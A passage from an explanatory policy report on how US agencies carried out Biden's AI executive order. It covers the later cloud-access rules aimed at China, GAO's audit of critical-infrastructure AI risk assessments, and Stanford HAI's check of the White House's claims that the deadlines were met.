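Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the proposal by late 2026. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instructions on AI training and foreign resellers, but Trump's 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, still provided a basis for the identity checks. BIS had listed that order, and not Biden's, among the legal authorities for the draft regulation. Commerce could therefore have tried to keep the training report too, although Trump's order was about hackers and their accounts.

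Policymakers in Washington have since shifted their attention from reporting requirements and hackers to restrictions on China. Export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American AI chips but do not clearly stop them from renting the same chips in another country. Cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

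The Remote Access Security Act would change that by letting Commerce require licenses for remote use of controlled technology. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. The House passed the new version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The Senate's own version covers users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), one of its sponsors. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank's brief, supports the aim but argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

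In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) says the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to report large foreign training runs.

The Trump administration then acted without waiting for Congress. In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered comments. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a license to supply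 advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Overseas data centers with such customers must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story.

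The new rule covers foreign-owned data centers, which the 2024 proposal would have covered only if they resold American cloud services. It also applies to much smaller customers. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that threshold, and they would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilization. Brevik would not count toward the threshold because it is a Norwegian company with no parent in an embargoed country. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to companies from the listed countries have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license.

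## Were the risk assessments and the other tasks really complete?

Nine agencies had to assess AI's risks to critical infrastructure, and all nine sent their assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as the order required. Auditors later found that none of the assessments properly measured how serious the risks were. The White House's broader claim that agencies had finished every 90-day task was wrong about at least one task and hard to check for several others.

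### The sector assessments

In section 4.3(a) of the order, Biden gave 90 days to the lead agency for each infrastructure sector and to other agencies with regulatory power over critical infrastructure. In that time, they had to assess how the use of AI might expose these systems to "critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber attacks", and consider ways to reduce the danger. They also had to coordinate with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, and repeat the exercise at least once a year. He encouraged independent regulators to contribute.

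The White House named only four of the nine agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed them all in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024). They divide the 16 sectors as follows:

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
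| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Agriculture and Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Defense | Defense industry |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

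DHS leads or co-leads ten of the sectors, so many of the assessments went from one part of the department to another. The total came to 17 because election infrastructure, part of the government facilities sector, had its own assessment.

None of the agencies appears to have published a full assessment. The Energy Department came closest, with a summary report in April 2024 on the benefits and risks of AI for energy infrastructure. Stanford HAI accepted the report as proof that the department had met the requirement, but found no conclusive public evidence that the other eight agencies had.

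### What the auditors found

GAO's auditors had access to all 17 assessments. They used existing federal guidance to identify six activities they considered the foundation of a sound risk assessment, and checked the list with experts, including some at DHS. They then judged whether the agencies had carried out each activity fully, partly or not at all.

| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
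|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify the potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 partly or not at all |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Agencies did best at listing the uses of AI. To identify a risk fully, they also had to describe the threat, the weakness it could exploit, how likely that was and the harm it would do. Most covered everything except likelihood, which only one assessment included.

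The gap matters because risk depends on both likelihood and harm. Suppose an AI failure at a power company would cost $100 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, while a failure at a water utility would cost $2 million and has a 1 in 10 chance. The expected yearly losses are $100,000 and $200,000. An official who knew only the size of the harm would treat the power failure as fifty times worse, although the water failure has twice the expected loss.

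The agencies proposed safeguards such as testing AI systems, adding backups and installing kill switches, but often did not say which risk each safeguard was for. One agency wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name them.

Agencies told GAO that 90 days was very little time, that uses of AI were changing quickly, and that they had little data on AI in their sectors. However, 17 of the 18 private-sector councils that answered GAO's questions said the agencies had asked for their input.

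GAO also blamed DHS. Most agencies had followed the department's template, which had no instructions to estimate likelihood, evaluate the level of risk or match safeguards to risks, and the assessments fell short on these same points. DHS also did not send out its list of risk categories (attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation) until December 2023, when less than two months remained.

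GAO's standard was stricter than Biden's. He had asked agencies to assess "potential risks" and consider ways to reduce them, without mentioning probabilities or rankings. The White House could fairly call most of the assessments complete by his standard. But one assessment contained none of the four elements of a risk, and one (possibly the same one) offered no safeguards, so at least one sector's assessment did not do what the order required. The findings also weaken the White House's claim that the assessments put the country "ahead of the curve".

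GAO recommended that DHS quickly fill the gaps in its guidance and template and share the new versions with all nine agencies. DHS had already issued an improved template in August 2024. It covered rankings and percentages and called for safeguards matched to particular uses of AI, but it still did not fully address likelihood. DHS agreed with the recommendation and promised more guidance by 31 March 2025, two months after the next assessments were due.

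### Guidelines for infrastructure owners

CISA compared the first assessments across sectors, and DHS drew on that analysis to write voluntary safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. DHS published them on 26 April 2024, a day before the order's 180-day deadline.

According to DHS, the agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which the department sorted into ten categories, such as forecasting, physical security and customer service. Companies had mostly adopted AI for work they had already partly automated. The agencies expected attackers to use AI to improve familiar methods of cyberattack. They recommended ordinary precautions, such as planning for incidents and training staff, and others specific to AI, such as validating data and models and having people monitor automated processes. This advice is fairly general, but little else from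 the assessments has become public.

Section 4.3(a) also led to a Treasury report on AI and cybersecurity in finance, published in March 2024, and to an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, which began with 22 members. Biden wanted to make at least some of the DHS guidelines compulsory, and gave White House officials 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate the first steps. Stanford HAI put that deadline at 22 December 2024, about four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

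The second round of assessments was due at the end of January 2025, and the revocation removed the yearly duty days before that deadline. It is unclear whether any agency finished its second assessment, and none appears to have published one. A defense act passed in 2021 still requires the lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors. They can include AI in that work, but the act does not require a separate yearly assessment of AI.

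GAO still lists its recommendation as open. DHS attributed the delay to a review of infrastructure policy under an executive order that Trump signed in March 2025. The review paused work on Biden's 2024 memorandum on protecting critical infrastructure. As of February 2026, DHS expected to finish its guidance by 31 March 2027, two years later than it had first told GAO.

### Stanford's check of the 90-day tasks

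On 21 February 2024, Stanford HAI published its attempt to verify the White House's claim that the tasks were complete. Its researchers looked for evidence other than the fact sheet that was public by 8 February, such as agency announcements, official documents and news reports. They marked a requirement "implemented" only if this evidence showed that the agency had finished. They marked it "in progress" if the agency had done only part of the work, if the extent of its progress was unclear, or if the task needed continuing effort. If they found no conclusive evidence, they marked it "not verifiably implemented".

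Of the 21 requirements due by the 90th day, the researchers marked 11 as implemented, eight as in progress and two as not verifiably implemented. They counted the first two groups as successes, which gave a success rate of 90%. But the White House had said "completed", and public evidence confirmed that for only 11 of the 21, or 52%.

The lower figure does not mean that agencies failed at the other ten tasks. The State Department, for example, had taken steps to speed up visa processing for AI specialists, but the order also called for it to keep visa appointments available, an ongoing task that it could not finish in 90 days.

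Stanford's count of implemented tasks was also lower because some of the work was secret. Among the security tasks, it marked only the proposed cloud rule as implemented, because that rule was public. It marked the infrastructure assessments as in progress because it could not confirm that DHS had received them. GAO later confirmed that it had. Stanford also marked both parts of the developers' reporting duty as in progress, partly because Commerce had not said which companies had to report.

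Security does not explain every gap in the public evidence. The White House reported that the Department of Transportation had created an AI working group and asked several of its advisory bodies for advice, but Stanford's researchers could find nothing specific outside the fact sheet to support this.

Stanford HAI welcomed the fact sheet and its table of actions and deadlines as a clear improvement on the secrecy around earlier orders on AI. It also found early work on eight requirements that the White House had not mentioned. But it criticized official reports for varying widely in detail and often consisting of broad statements that outsiders could not check. For example, the White House credited the Small Business Administration in the table with confirming that small firms could use its main support programs to pay for AI. By the end of May, Stanford HAI had found no independent evidence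 of this.

The researchers suggested a central public record of the government's work on AI policy. AI.gov had served that purpose for earlier orders, but the administration had begun using it mostly for recruitment and public comments on draft rules. The fact sheet's table has since become harder to find. The archived White House copy includes the sentence introducing the table but not the table itself. Stanford's tracker preserves the wording of many of the entries.

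### A framework five months late

GAO could go further than Stanford because it could request agencies' internal documents and interview their officials. In *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (September 2024), it examined 13 of the order's requirements on managing AI and hiring specialists. It chose requirements that were due by the end of March, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. It found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 by June 2024.

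This is good evidence that agencies took the order seriously, but GAO was checking only that they had done the work, regardless of when. One of the 13 was the framework for prioritizing generative AI products for government cloud-security approval. Biden had told the General Services Administration to "develop and issue" it within 90 days. GAO's table lists the framework as due in January 2024 and issued on 27 June, five months late.

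The White House had listed this task as complete in January. It may have been counting a draft, but a draft would not have met the instruction to issue the framework. The claim that agencies had completed "all of the 90-day actions" was therefore false for at least this task.

GAO also accepted some fairly thin evidence. Biden had asked the board of the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computer systems, to "consider" giving priority to AI projects. GAO marked this as fully implemented after officials said the board had discussed the idea at two meetings in November 2023. The board later invited agencies to submit AI projects, and six had done so by June, but a discussion alone would have met the requirement. GAO gave the same rating to the instructions on listing agencies' uses of AI, although the budget office had issued the existing version months before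 Biden signed the order and had published its update only as a draft.

### The later claims of completion

The White House later made broader claims in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), published on 29 April, which reported that agencies had completed all the 180-day actions "on schedule", after completing each of the earlier ones. The cloud-security framework did not appear for another two months.

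Some of the 180-day tasks are also hard to trace. Biden had told the State Department to set up a program to identify AI experts overseas and attract them to the United States. By 31 May, more than a month after the deadline, Stanford HAI had found no statement about it from the department or the White House.

In July the White House reported in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) that agencies had also completed all the 270-day actions on schedule. On the order's first anniversary, it announced in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that they had "completed on schedule each action" due in the past year, "more than one hundred in all". That statement is also false because the framework was late, though missing one deadline out of more than a hundred would still be an unusually good record. It is unclear how many other deadlines agencies missed, because Stanford last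 updated its tracker in June 2024 and GAO's 13 requirements were a small and fairly easy sample.

### The case for secrecy

There were good reasons not to publish some of the missing evidence. A detailed assessment of where AI makes the power grid or the water supply vulnerable would be useful to an attacker. In February 2024, American agencies and their foreign partners warned that hackers sponsored by the Chinese government were trying to position themselves inside critical infrastructure in preparation for a crisis. Stanford HAI accepted that publishing the assessments could endanger national security. Even a list of agencies that had missed the deadline might show an enemy which sectors were unprepared. GAO took a similar view and did not identify the agency or sector that each finding concerned.

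The need for secrecy is a strong argument against publishing the assessments in full, but a weaker one against publishing anything about their quality, because GAO reported on all 17 without identifying any individual sector's weaknesses. The White House could have done something similar in January, for instance by saying how many assessments had estimated the likelihood of an attack. Secrecy also didn't justify leaving out details of the Transportation Department's advisory work.

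### The innovation programs after the order

Of the innovation programs in the fact sheet, the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared computing power, was the most likely to still be running in 2026. Congress had begun planning it before Biden's order, and the Trump administration renewed the government's commitment to it in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*. Stanford HAI also noted that many of the plan's provisions lacked timelines, responsible agencies or funding.

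The first Regional Innovation Engines had guaranteed money for only two years, so they needed further funding to continue past early 2026. The government's AI hiring campaign and the health department's AI task force were less secure, because their mandates came from Biden's order and ended when Trump revoked it.
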